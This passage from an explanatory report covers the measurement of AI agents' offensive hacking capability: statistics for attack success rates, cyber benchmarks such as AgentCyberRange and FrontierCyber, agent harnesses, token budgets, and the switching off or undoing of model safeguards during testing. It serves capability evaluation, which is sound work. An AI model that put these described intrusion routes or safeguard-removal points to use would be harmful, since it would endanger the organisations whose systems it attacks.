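The formula in many textbooks uses the observed rate r inside the square root instead of p. After five successes in five runs, this makes the square root zero and shrinks the interval to exactly 100%, even though five runs can't prove that the attack never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative for small tests. In their simulations with 100 results each, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

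The problem is worse in smaller tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that, with 15 pass-or-fail results, a standard textbook interval contained the true rate 72% of the time and the Wilson interval 96%. A 95% confidence level means that about 95% of intervals from repeated tests would contain the true rate, not that any particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

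Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many runs. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each model and target, which is enough to detect a large difference, such as 75% against 35%, about four times in five. Detecting smaller differences takes closer to 100 runs.

All of these calculations assume that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. Claude's chance of success fell as the outages accumulated, so the interval of 51% to 70% is too narrow as a forecast for another night.

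### At least one success in k tries

When an intruder can keep trying, the chance of at least one success matters more than the average success rate per run. For k independent tries, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on each try. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 independent tries, but a tester who made five runs would have a 77% chance of seeing no success.

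A long series of failures may not be reassuring. After 100 failures in 100 runs, the Wilson interval for the success rate still extends to 3.7%. At that rate, an intruder with 50 independent tries would have an 85% chance of succeeding at least once.

In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, models found the flag in 30% to 60% of runs on some challenges, and the company concluded that four or five runs would probably be enough. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a 76% chance of at least one success in four runs at a 30% success rate, and 99% in five runs at 60%. Irregular states that it assumes the attacker can retry without consequence, which would not hold if a failed try alerted a defender.

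Tries also aren't independent when they share a cause of failure. If one try fails because of an outage, the next will probably fail too. A model that lacks a necessary skill may fail every time. Dependence can also help the attacker, if the agent remembers what went wrong and avoids it next time.

Testers make a similar error when they average success rates over several targets before using the formula. In Zhu and colleagues' test on 14 web flaws, single attempts succeeded 18% of the time. The formula would predict success on 63% of the flaws within five attempts, but the agents succeeded on 42%. They seem to have kept failing on the same flaws, where more attempts helped little. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes more generally that an average doesn't show whether an agent always fails on the same tasks or fails unpredictably. Testers can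 avoid the error by calculating the chance of at least one success for each target separately and then averaging the results.

Putting an observed rate into the formula also causes trouble when there are few runs. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) demonstrates with simulations that this estimate is biased, and uses a better one. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate for k tries is

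1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose one run in five succeeded and the tester wants the chance of success within three tries. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs, and six of them include the successful one, so the estimate is 60%. Putting 20% into the simple formula gives 49%.

The better estimate needs at least k runs on each target, so measuring success within 50 tries takes at least 50 runs. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) propose avoiding this requirement by first estimating how success rates vary across a whole set of tasks. With five runs per task, the error in their estimates of repeated success over 60 tries was about a tenth to a half of the simple method's. But they tested it on mathematics and science questions, and with only 30 tasks the intervals were still 25 to 30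 percentage points wide.

### Merging the findings of several runs

Two runs that each fail can succeed together if they find different things. Based on Erdem's counts, if GPT-4o-mini's runs were independent, there would be an 81% chance that at least one of two runs reached all three goals, and at least an 87% chance that the two runs reached all three between them.

*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) builds a test protocol around this idea. Security researchers first list the known flaws in each target. The agent attacks the target several times and reports every suspected flaw. A language model compares the reports with the list, and a matching procedure counts each known flaw only once. The testers then merge the findings from all the runs, remove duplicates and score them as a single campaign. Periodically, experts review reports that matched nothing,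 because some may describe real flaws missing from the list.

The score's two main parts are recall, the share of known flaws that the agent found, and precision, the share of its reports that were correct. Merging more runs can only add to the flaws found, but it also collects the false alarms from every run. For a company that pays people to check each report, the additional flaws found may not justify the cost of checking the extra reports.

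Conde and colleagues tried the protocol on three practice applications with 108 known flaws between them. They ran each system three times on each application, each time in a clean environment with no memory of the other runs. No system found all the flaws in one run. Merging the three runs nearly doubled the recall of Strix, a system using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it remained comparatively precise. PentAGI used the same model but accumulated so many false alarms that its merged score, on a measure that favours precision, fell below its single-run average.

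The difference seems to come from how much the runs overlapped. Ethiack's *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2* reports that on one target, 75% of PentAGI's correct findings appeared in all three runs, while Strix's findings overlapped much less. An agent whose findings vary from run to run may therefore be more useful over a campaign than its average suggests.

Five of the paper's six authors work for Ethiack, which sells automated penetration testing. The paper leaves out the company's own product, Hackian, but the blog post ranks it above the competing systems. This commercial interest doesn't invalidate the protocol, and the team has published its code and list of flaws. An independent ranking would be more convincing, though, especially since Ethiack's researchers helped decide which flaws count.

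When a difference is not statistically significant, Conde and colleagues suggest also looking at its size relative to the variation between runs. But three runs give only a rough estimate of that variation, so a large apparent effect could still be mostly luck.

### What the 400 runs cannot show

Erdem's runs give fairly precise success rates, but only for one weak machine. The web shop is also a public training application, so the models' training data may include solutions to it.

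The study has no baseline either. The prompt specified which tools to use and the order of the attack, and ordinary tools can find the kinds of weaknesses the target had. A fixed script running the same tools might have reached all three goals every time.

With nobody defending the machine, the models typically achieved their first success within 15 to 30 seconds. Erdem suggests that defenders would have about that long to react to the first scan, but warns against treating the figure as universal. An intruder who expected to be watched might work much more slowly to avoid notice.

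The target was also too easy for measuring the strongest attackers. Claude Sonnet 4, which already had successors in March 2026, reached all three goals in every uninterrupted run, so even a much more capable model could do no better on this test.

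## Choosing many different targets

Erdem's 400 runs all attacked the same kind of machine. Testers need many different scenarios to get results that apply more widely, and they can create or find these scenarios in several ways.

### AgentCyberRange

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of targets built at Fudan University. One part contains 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, including blogs, online shops and AI tools. The other contains eight simulated company networks with 156 machines between them. Only 43 of the machines are on the intended attack routes. The rest are decoys and supporting services, so an agent has to work out which machines are worth attacking.

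The researchers tested six AI systems, each a model paired with a harness. All six had the same instructions and attack tools, with limits of 150 steps per web application, 500 steps per network and two hours per task. Each system made three runs.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in the company's Codex harness, did best, averaging 16.1% on the web flaws and 31.7% on the networks. The paper doesn't state the total behind the network percentages, but the single-run figures are all multiples of 1/41, so 31.7% is probably 13 of 41 machines. If success in any of the three runs counts, the scores rise to 28.2% and 43.9%. Across the three runs, GPT-5.5 found 31 web flaws, 14 of them in only one run each.

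Testing agents on so many targets showed where they tended to fail. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from an application's start page, but only 11% of those six away. The leading systems took over almost everything on some networks but got no further than the entry point on others. In one failed case, agents broke into a company wiki but didn't search it thoroughly for the passwords they needed at the next stage.

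Liu and colleagues call the network tasks "post-exploitation", which normally means what an intruder does after gaining a foothold. But the agents start with only the addresses of the exposed machines and must first break into one. A low score may therefore mean that the agent couldn't get in, rather than that it couldn't move around inside. The network scores also leave out 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue, though refusals would hinder an attacker too.

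### What hints do to the threat model

The researchers repeated the tests with two levels of hints. For the web applications, the first level identified the vulnerable pages, and the second added the type of flaw on each page. For the networks, the first level provided a map, and the second added details of specific weaknesses, such as known flaws or the location of leaked passwords. The table shows the average success rate over three runs, in per cent.

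| Model | Web: no hints | Web: pages | Web: pages and flaw types | Network: no hints | Network: map | Network: map and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 32.5 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
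| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 13.0 |

A hint changes what the attacker knows at the start, which is part of the threat model. GPT-5.5's 31.7% applies to an intruder who has only the addresses of the exposed machines, and its 46.3% applies to one who also has a map of the network and a list of its weaknesses, perhaps from a stolen security report. Quoting the 46.3% as the risk from an uninformed outsider would overstate that risk by almost half.

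Hints also help diagnose failures. GPT-5.5's web score doubled when the hints named the pages to attack, which suggests finding the right page was a large part of the difficulty. It still failed on two-thirds of the flaws when the hints gave both the page and the type of flaw, so exploiting them was hard too. On the networks, the map made almost no difference to GPT-5.5's score, while details of the weaknesses raised it by 14 percentage points.

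The web hints listed the vulnerable pages, which saved the agent a search and also directed it toward flaws that would earn credit. The scoring program gave credit only for the 110 flaws on its list, and agents sometimes found real flaws that weren't on it. GPT-5.5, for example, found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular tool for generating images and other media. Part of the rise from 16.1% to 32.1% may therefore come from agents spending less effort on flaws that earned nothing.

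Small differences in the table could easily be chance. With three runs on eight networks, one or two early failures can move an average by several points. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower with a map than without one, though a correct map seems unlikely to make an attacker that much worse.

### Planted flaws and publicly known flaws

Liu and colleagues planted 36 of the 110 web flaws themselves. In WordPress, for example, they removed a safety check from a function that an attacker can reach only after getting into the administrators' area. A tester who plants a flaw knows that a solution exists, can decide how deep to hide the flaw, and can be sure that nobody has published it. But planted flaws reflect the tester's idea of a mistake, and programmers under deadline make other kinds. An agent that is good at noticing a missing check may be less good at noticing two pieces of code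 that are each correct but unsafe together.

Another 56 were publicly known flaws that programmers made in real software, which makes them more realistic but also more prone to contamination. NIST found this problem with Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-5 solved tasks using solutions it found online in three instances, and OpenAI's o3 did so in one. Selecting known flaws also favors software that researchers can rebuild, as in Fang and colleagues' test of 15 flaws.

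The remaining 18 were real flaws that were not yet public, and the researchers reported them to the developers before including them. Some of the publicly known flaws also have no published exploit. Both make it harder for a model to succeed from memory. The protection is temporary, though, because the team has published the whole dataset and later models may train on it.

### Rebuilding real incidents

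Irregular bases *CyScenarioBench* on real intrusions. The company identifies the attacker's decisions and constraints in an incident and turns them into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions for each step. It then builds a new environment where the AI can follow those routes. Some environments include monitoring tools, meeting recordings that contain passwords, and simulated employees the AI can try to deceive.

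Rebuilding past incidents tests whether an agent can carry a plan through many dependent steps and recover from its own errors, which tests of separate flaws in separate applications can't show. It also gives testers a better reason to think the attack routes matter, because attackers have used similar ones. But testers can only rebuild incidents that somebody noticed and investigated, so the benchmark probably leaves out the attacks that were hardest to detect.

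Irregular concedes that a simulation can't fully reproduce the complexity, defenders and people of a live company. It keeps the scenarios private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check whether they are realistic or fairly scored.

On this benchmark, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of runs on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

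### Real products with nothing planted

For FrontierCyber, Irregular gives the AI a current, off-the-shelf piece of software or hardware and a goal that testers can verify, such as running code on it. The company does not plant a flaw or plan a route to the goal. The AI may have to find a flaw that nobody knew about, or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration.

A success here is unusually informative because it reveals a weakness in a product that people use. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The new flaws Astra found included one in a widely used database system that let an attacker run commands on the server, and one that let a phone app change or delete text messages it only had permission to read.

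Failures are harder to interpret. In a scenario with a planted flaw, the tester knows that an agent that fails has missed something. But the 140 challenges that GPT-6 Astra didn't solve may include some that nobody could solve in the set-up provided. A stronger model could show that they are solvable by solving them, but if it failed too, testers still wouldn't know.

Such a benchmark is also hard to keep constant. When the testers report a flaw, the manufacturer should repair it, and the updated product is then a different target. Irregular handled this by comparing both models on the same snapshot of the benchmark. It also withheld the technical details of the new flaws because some devices may still have them, so outsiders can't yet check those results.

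A benchmark can use real products and still test them under unrealistic conditions. In a browser challenge, GPT-6 Astra got its code running inside the browser, but the testers had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such code. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it. A company's five-year-old, carelessly configured server may also be much easier to break into than the current version of the same product, so a model's failure on FrontierCyber is weak evidence about the security of a typical company.

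Irregular sorted the challenges in advance by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels predicted the results poorly below the Elite level. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The testers may have misjudged what is difficult for an AI, or the groups may have been small enough for chance to matter. Either way, the overall 38% depends on the mix of challenges, and including more Elite ones would have lowered it.

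### The benchmark's own items and the wider class

Most readers of a benchmark score want to know about similar systems elsewhere rather than the particular targets tested. Two NIST documents discuss generalizing from tested targets to other systems.

NIST's draft AI 800-2, released on 30 January 2026 and open for comment until 31 March, sets out practices for automated benchmarks. Its first part covers defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, which includes the choice of targets. The second covers running the tests, and the third covers analysing and reporting the results, including what the tester may conclude from the chosen targets. In July, NAAIMES (2026) still referred evaluators to the draft for the additional problems that agents raise.

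By early December, NIST's list of announcements included no final version of AI 800-2. The agency had moved on to another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for "super intelligence". That draft is numbered SP 2400-801 and is not in the AI 800 series, so a final version of AI 800-2 might also appear under a different number.

The other document, AI 800-3, is a finished report on statistics. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well the AI does on the items in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do across the wider class of similar items that could have been included.

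Benchmark accuracy (on the tested targets) and generalised accuracy (across the wider set they represent) may have the same best estimate, but the uncertainty differs. A tester who cares only about ten particular networks can make the estimate as precise as they like by repeating runs on them. If the ten networks stand for thousands of others, the tester must also allow for the chance that these ten were unusually easy or hard. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

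Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalised linear mixed models for this. In its simplest form, such a model describes the chance p of success on an item as

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + d

Here a is the AI's ability and d is how easy the item is. If a is 0, the AI has a 50% chance on an average item, a 73% chance on an item with d = 1, and a 27% chance on one with d = −1. "Mixed" means the method treats ability as a fixed quantity but each item's d as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution. From the results, the tester estimates the AI's ability, each item's d, and how widely d varies across the class. Averaging p over that distribution gives the generalised accuracy.

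The researchers tried the method on 22 language models and three question-and-answer benchmarks. It gave estimates similar to those from ordinary averaging, but with narrower confidence intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, including one about the shape of the distribution, although the method provides ways to check some of them. None of the three benchmarks tests attacks.

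The method can also separate differences between items from inconsistency on the same item. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about data tables and one about logical fallacies, but the averages don't show that the results varied for different reasons. On the table questions, the models were fairly consistent when they repeated a question, but did much better on some questions than others. On the fallacy questions, more of the variation came from different answers to the same question. On one of the benchmarks, the question writers' difficulty labels were also only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models, much like the labels in FrontierCyber.

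The tester can't calculate which wider class of attacks a benchmark's scores apply to. AgentCyberRange leaves out phishing, attacks on cloud permissions and attacks on Windows domains, which many companies use to manage staff accounts. Its scores can't be extended to those attacks, however narrow the confidence interval is.

### More scenarios or more runs?

Suppose a tester has S scenarios and runs the AI R times on each. The result of any run is the average success rate for the wider class, plus a difference due to the scenario, plus a difference due to chance in that run. Repeating a scenario averages out the chance in the runs, but every repeat includes the same difference due to the scenario. The variance of the overall average is therefore

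between-scenario variance / S + run variance / (S × R)

The standard error is the square root of this. Take a standard deviation of 0.4 between scenarios and 0.3 between runs of the same scenario. These values fit an AI that succeeds half the time overall, because the two variances must then add up to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With 50 runs in all, the tester gets:

| Scenarios | Runs on each | Scenario part of the variance | Run part of the variance | Standard error |
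|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.1600 | 0.0018 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.0160 | 0.0018 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.0032 | 0.0018 | 0.07 |

With one scenario, even a million runs would leave the standard error at 0.40. In the other case NIST distinguishes, where the tester only wants to know about the scenarios used, the scenario part disappears and the standard error is about 0.04 in every row.

CyScenarioBench has ten scenarios. If GPT-6 Astra's results vary across them as much as in this example, its 59% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 26 percentage points either way as an estimate for the wider class of such intrusions.

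One run on each of 50 scenarios gives the smallest error, but it has a cost. The tester can't tell a scenario that the AI always fails from one where it was unlucky, and can't estimate the two variances separately. Building scenarios is also expensive, as Zhu and colleagues found with CVE-Bench. If building a scenario costs as much as c runs, the most precise estimate for a fixed budget comes from about

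R = (run standard deviation / between-scenario standard deviation) × √c

runs on each. With the values above and c = 100, that is seven or eight runs. Once the scenarios exist, the building cost is gone and it is better to use all of them before repeating any.

Comparing two AI systems takes fewer scenarios than estimating either system's score, provided both attempt the same scenarios. A scenario that is hard for both lowers both scores, so it has little effect on the difference between them. GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber is therefore better established than Astra's score of 38%.

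Some scenarios suit one system better than another, and these advantages don't cancel out. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford student project, Ho ran four models once each on a business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found eight of the website's 11 listed flaws and Claude Haiku found seven. At the water plant, Claude Haiku found eight of ten and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found two. A tester who used only the website would have rated the two models about equal.

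Ho also scored how safely the models worked, such as whether they disrupted the service or exposed personal data. About 75% of the estimated variance in those scores came from differences between models, 22% from particular models doing better or worse in particular scenarios, and 3% from differences between scenarios. Each model ran each scenario only once, so the 22% also includes chance. These percentages are very rough because there were only eight runs, and Ho doesn't treat the result as a ranking.

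### Scenarios that share a design

The formula assumes that the scenarios are independent draws from the wider class. Scenarios built from the same template aren't independent, because whatever makes one easy for an AI probably makes the others easy too.

Suppose half of the between-scenario variance in the example comes from the template (0.08) and half from details that differ within a template (0.08). A tester makes 50 scenarios from five templates and runs each once. The variance is now

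0.08/5 + 0.08/50 + 0.09/50 = 0.0194

and the standard error is 0.14, twice the 0.07 for 50 unrelated scenarios. It is slightly worse than the 0.13 for ten unrelated scenarios with five runs each. Adding more scenarios from the same five templates could never bring it below 0.13.

Results on AgentCyberRange's 110 web flaws are not independent. Four of the 15 applications contain 55 of the flaws, and an agent that can't log in to one of these applications may miss most of the flaws in it. The machines in the eight networks depend on one another even more, since an agent that fails on an early machine may never reach the later ones. A Wilson interval that treated the web flaws as 110 independent results would put GPT-5.5's rate at about 10% to 24%, which is probably too narrow a range for web applications in general.

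A tester can reduce the problem by drawing on several sources. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied agent benchmarks in areas such as programming, web browsing and customer service. It estimated reliability, the share of the variation in models' scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. For ranking models across different kinds of task, the projected reliability was 0.44 when all the tasks came from one benchmark and 0.75 when the same number came from nine.

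Their figures don't come from attack tests, but the same reasoning applies here. Six security experts helped build AgentCyberRange, and every target runs in the same kind of software container. If those choices favour one model, another hundred flaws from the same team might favour it too. A few dozen scenarios from a different team would be a better check.

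## Choosing the model, its tools and its budget

A benchmark score also depends on the attacker's model, harness and budget, and on whether the model's safeguards are enabled.

### The Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduced the Cyber Weapon Index, which ranks models by how well they attack. Booz Allen, a contractor to the US military and civil government, tested nine American and nine Chinese models and gave each two scores.

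The Vulnerability Research Score measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. The two test programs were a small one with a planted flaw and a large library in actual use that had a genuine, previously unreported flaw.

The Kill Chain Attainment Score measures how far a model gets through an intrusion, which Booz Allen divides into seven stages, from scouting the network to taking control of it as an administrator. The target was a live network run with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and computers. Each model attacked it both with an employee's stolen login and from outside without one. The index is the average of the two scores.

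Booz Allen scored the intrusions using network traffic, the machines' logs, intrusion-detection sensors and the transcripts. A model got no credit for wrongly reporting that it had taken over the network.

| Model | Vulnerability research | Kill chain | Furthest stage reached | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Control of the network | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | Control of the network | 49 |
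| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | Moving to other machines | 46 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | Control of the network | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | Moving to other machines | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | Control of the network | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | Obtaining passwords | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | Getting in | 13 |

Models with the same average score can differ in ways that matter. Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 both average 38, but Muse Spark is much better at intrusion and Kimi K3 at finding flaws. A company worried about stolen passwords should look only at the kill-chain score.

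The "furthest stage" column is also easy to misread. GLM-5.2 took control of the network and Claude Opus 4.8 didn't, but Opus has the higher kill-chain score. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, was puzzled that Booz Allen credited fewer models with the full attack than had reached the objective, and concluded that a model must take control reliably to get full marks. Claude Mythos took control in every attempt with the stolen login, and was the only model to succeed from outside. Booz Allen repeated each test but doesn't state how many times, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

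Booz Allen's account of its vulnerability results is hard to follow. It says models of every kind scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, but eight of the 18 have a Vulnerability Research Score of 0. It also says all nine leading models it tested through their providers scored zero on the genuine flaw, but then says Anthropic's best models identified it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* notes the conflict over the genuine flaw and suggests that the zero reflects how the models were scored and doesn't mean every attempt failed.

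### How a harness changed the ranking

For the ranking, each model issued commands one at a time, with no set of tools to choose from and no supporting software, which makes it easier to attribute differences in scores to the models. But few attackers would work this way, and Claude Sonnet rivalled Claude Mythos when Booz Allen paired it with an attack harness. The Next Web identifies the model as Sonnet 5, which had ranked 15th of 18, and says the harness closed a 67-point gap.

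The 67-point figure is probably too exact. Booz Allen published no score for Sonnet with the harness, and "rivalled" may refer only to the intrusion. It also didn't report how Mythos performed with the same harness, which might have restored Mythos's lead. The result still shows that a model near the bottom of the ranking can be part of a strong attacker. Booz Allen concedes that it doesn't know what the Chinese and open-weight models could do with harnesses tuned for them.

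Testing without a harness is a reasonable way to compare models' unaided skill. To estimate the threat to a network, testers should give each model the best harness available and report which harness they used with the score.

Later in September, Booz Allen reissued the report with an addendum that covered newer models and replaced the first rankings where noted. It left the original text unchanged as a record of the first findings. Sanabria reads the new results as showing that GPT-6 Astra, like Mythos, got full marks and that three other models occasionally completed the attack.

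By 28 October, Booz Allen had tested 30 models. Claude Opus 5 ranked first, taking control of the network in every attempt under both conditions. GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model that people can run on their own computers, entered in seventh place with a kill-chain score of 70, compared with the previous Chinese best of 47. The original finding that only one model could complete the attack was therefore out of date within weeks.

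Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these results. On 2 September, it announced the index together with Vellox Labs Guile, a product for disrupting autonomous attacks. In the report, the firm also says its countermeasures cut attackers' success by more than 95%, but according to The Next Web, nobody has independently verified that figure. The firm's commercial interest is a weak reason to doubt scores based on logs, but a stronger reason to doubt its forecasts, such as its prediction that most models would match Mythos within six months.

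### Tests that stop too early

Testers often limit a run by tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of a much higher limit than usual. The researchers, from AISI, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five runs per task.

Two of the benchmarks involved attacks: a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with up to 100 million. The other five covered programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The table shows how much their average scores rose between the top of the usual budget range and the new limit.

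| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

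More tokens don't help on every benchmark. The medical score barely changed even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. The programming benchmarks already had large budgets, so the new limits were a much smaller change.

On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one.

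"Still improving" has a precise and rather generous meaning here. McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

slope = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

A model counted as still improving if the slope was at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, a gain of 0.3 points from the last doubling was enough. The finding shows that the scores hadn't reached a ceiling, but it doesn't show that the models were close to much higher scores.

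A success rate measured at one budget is therefore a minimum for larger budgets. Stopping attempts early can also distort comparisons between models. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. They then rescored the same attempts, counting any that had cost more than $0.80 as a failure. At the lower limit, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 74.4% to 55.6%, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 94.0% to 91.5%, so the gap between them grew from 20 percentage points to 36.

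This method lets a tester calculate the score at every smaller budget from one set of long runs. The agents weren't told about the limits, though, and an agent told it had only 80 cents might have worked differently.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of success against budget and comparing models at the same budget. The low end of the curve is relevant to attackers with little money, and the high end to governments and well-funded criminal groups. Newer models usually gained more from large budgets because they solved harder tasks, so a benchmark that keeps its old budget limit may miss much of the progress between model generations.

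### An attacker who improves the agent

Attackers can also use computing power to improve the agent itself. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps on a small budget, equivalent to eight hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The attacker in its threat model has no stronger model to learn from and no outside information.

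The researchers used an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and 100 tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students. They discarded ten unsolvable tasks, used 54 to develop the agent and kept 36 for the final test. Without this split, the agent might have learned only the tasks it was tested on.

The score on the 36 test tasks rose by more than 40% relative to the original agent. A 40% relative gain would take an agent from 50% to 70%, for example, or about seven more tasks. The figure won't apply to today's best models, because an agent that already solves 90% of a benchmark can't improve its score by 40%. School competition tasks are also a narrow sample of attacks. But the gain is large for such a small budget, and it shows that a model's score on release day may understate what an attacker can do with it later.

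Wei and colleagues also separate targets that an attacker can reset from those that keep the effects of earlier attempts. A program copied to the attacker's own computer starts fresh every time, while a login page may lock the account after several failures. They allow only one run against a target that can't be reset, so any improvement has to be made before that run.

### Which model for which question

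To find out what AI can do at all, the tester should use the strongest model available with its safeguards off. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, filters that block requests, and checks on who may have an account. Testing without them shows what could happen if they failed, if someone stole the model, or if an approved user misused it. It also gives defenders early notice of abilities that other models may soon have.

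To measure what a member of the public can do with a product today, the tester should use the public version with its safeguards on. The tester should also use an ordinary account, since some providers relax restrictions for verified customers.

Evaluators can also test open-weight models to measure what attackers can do when no provider can observe or stop them. The developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone can download, run and modify them. The developer can't withdraw those copies or monitor their use, and users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

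In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI measured the gap by looking for an earlier closed model with a similar score and comparing release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on 70 short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated networks. AISI gives the network comparison less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks.

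The short tasks had a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, far below the 50 million at which McFadyen and colleagues found scores still rising. AISI checked the higher limit and found that the same models matched.

The lag of four to seven months comes from past models. Defenders can't use it to predict when an open-weight model will match today's best closed models, and AISI warns against doing so. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought unusually large jumps in April 2026, and open-weight developers may need less than four months or more than seven to match them.

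UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July, before Moonshot released the model's weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 flaws in a browser component, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The most capable models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

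On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, and the best closed model in seven of ten. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 2% to 40% and 40% to 89%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards for this comparison, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The results therefore compare the models' abilities fairly, but they don't show which model would be most useful to a criminal with an ordinary account. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 succeeded in 86.3% of its attempts on Cybench, while Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused every task.

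### Refusing and failing

A refusal and a failed attack both leave the target unharmed, but only the failed attack shows that the model lacked the skill, tools or budget to succeed. A model that refuses may have all three, and could succeed if its safeguard were removed or didn't trigger.

Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals separately, so each model's 117 attempts on Cybench can be split into three groups. The counts below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

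| Model | Solved | Refused | Tried and failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 110 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 101 | 0 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 10 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 | 0 |
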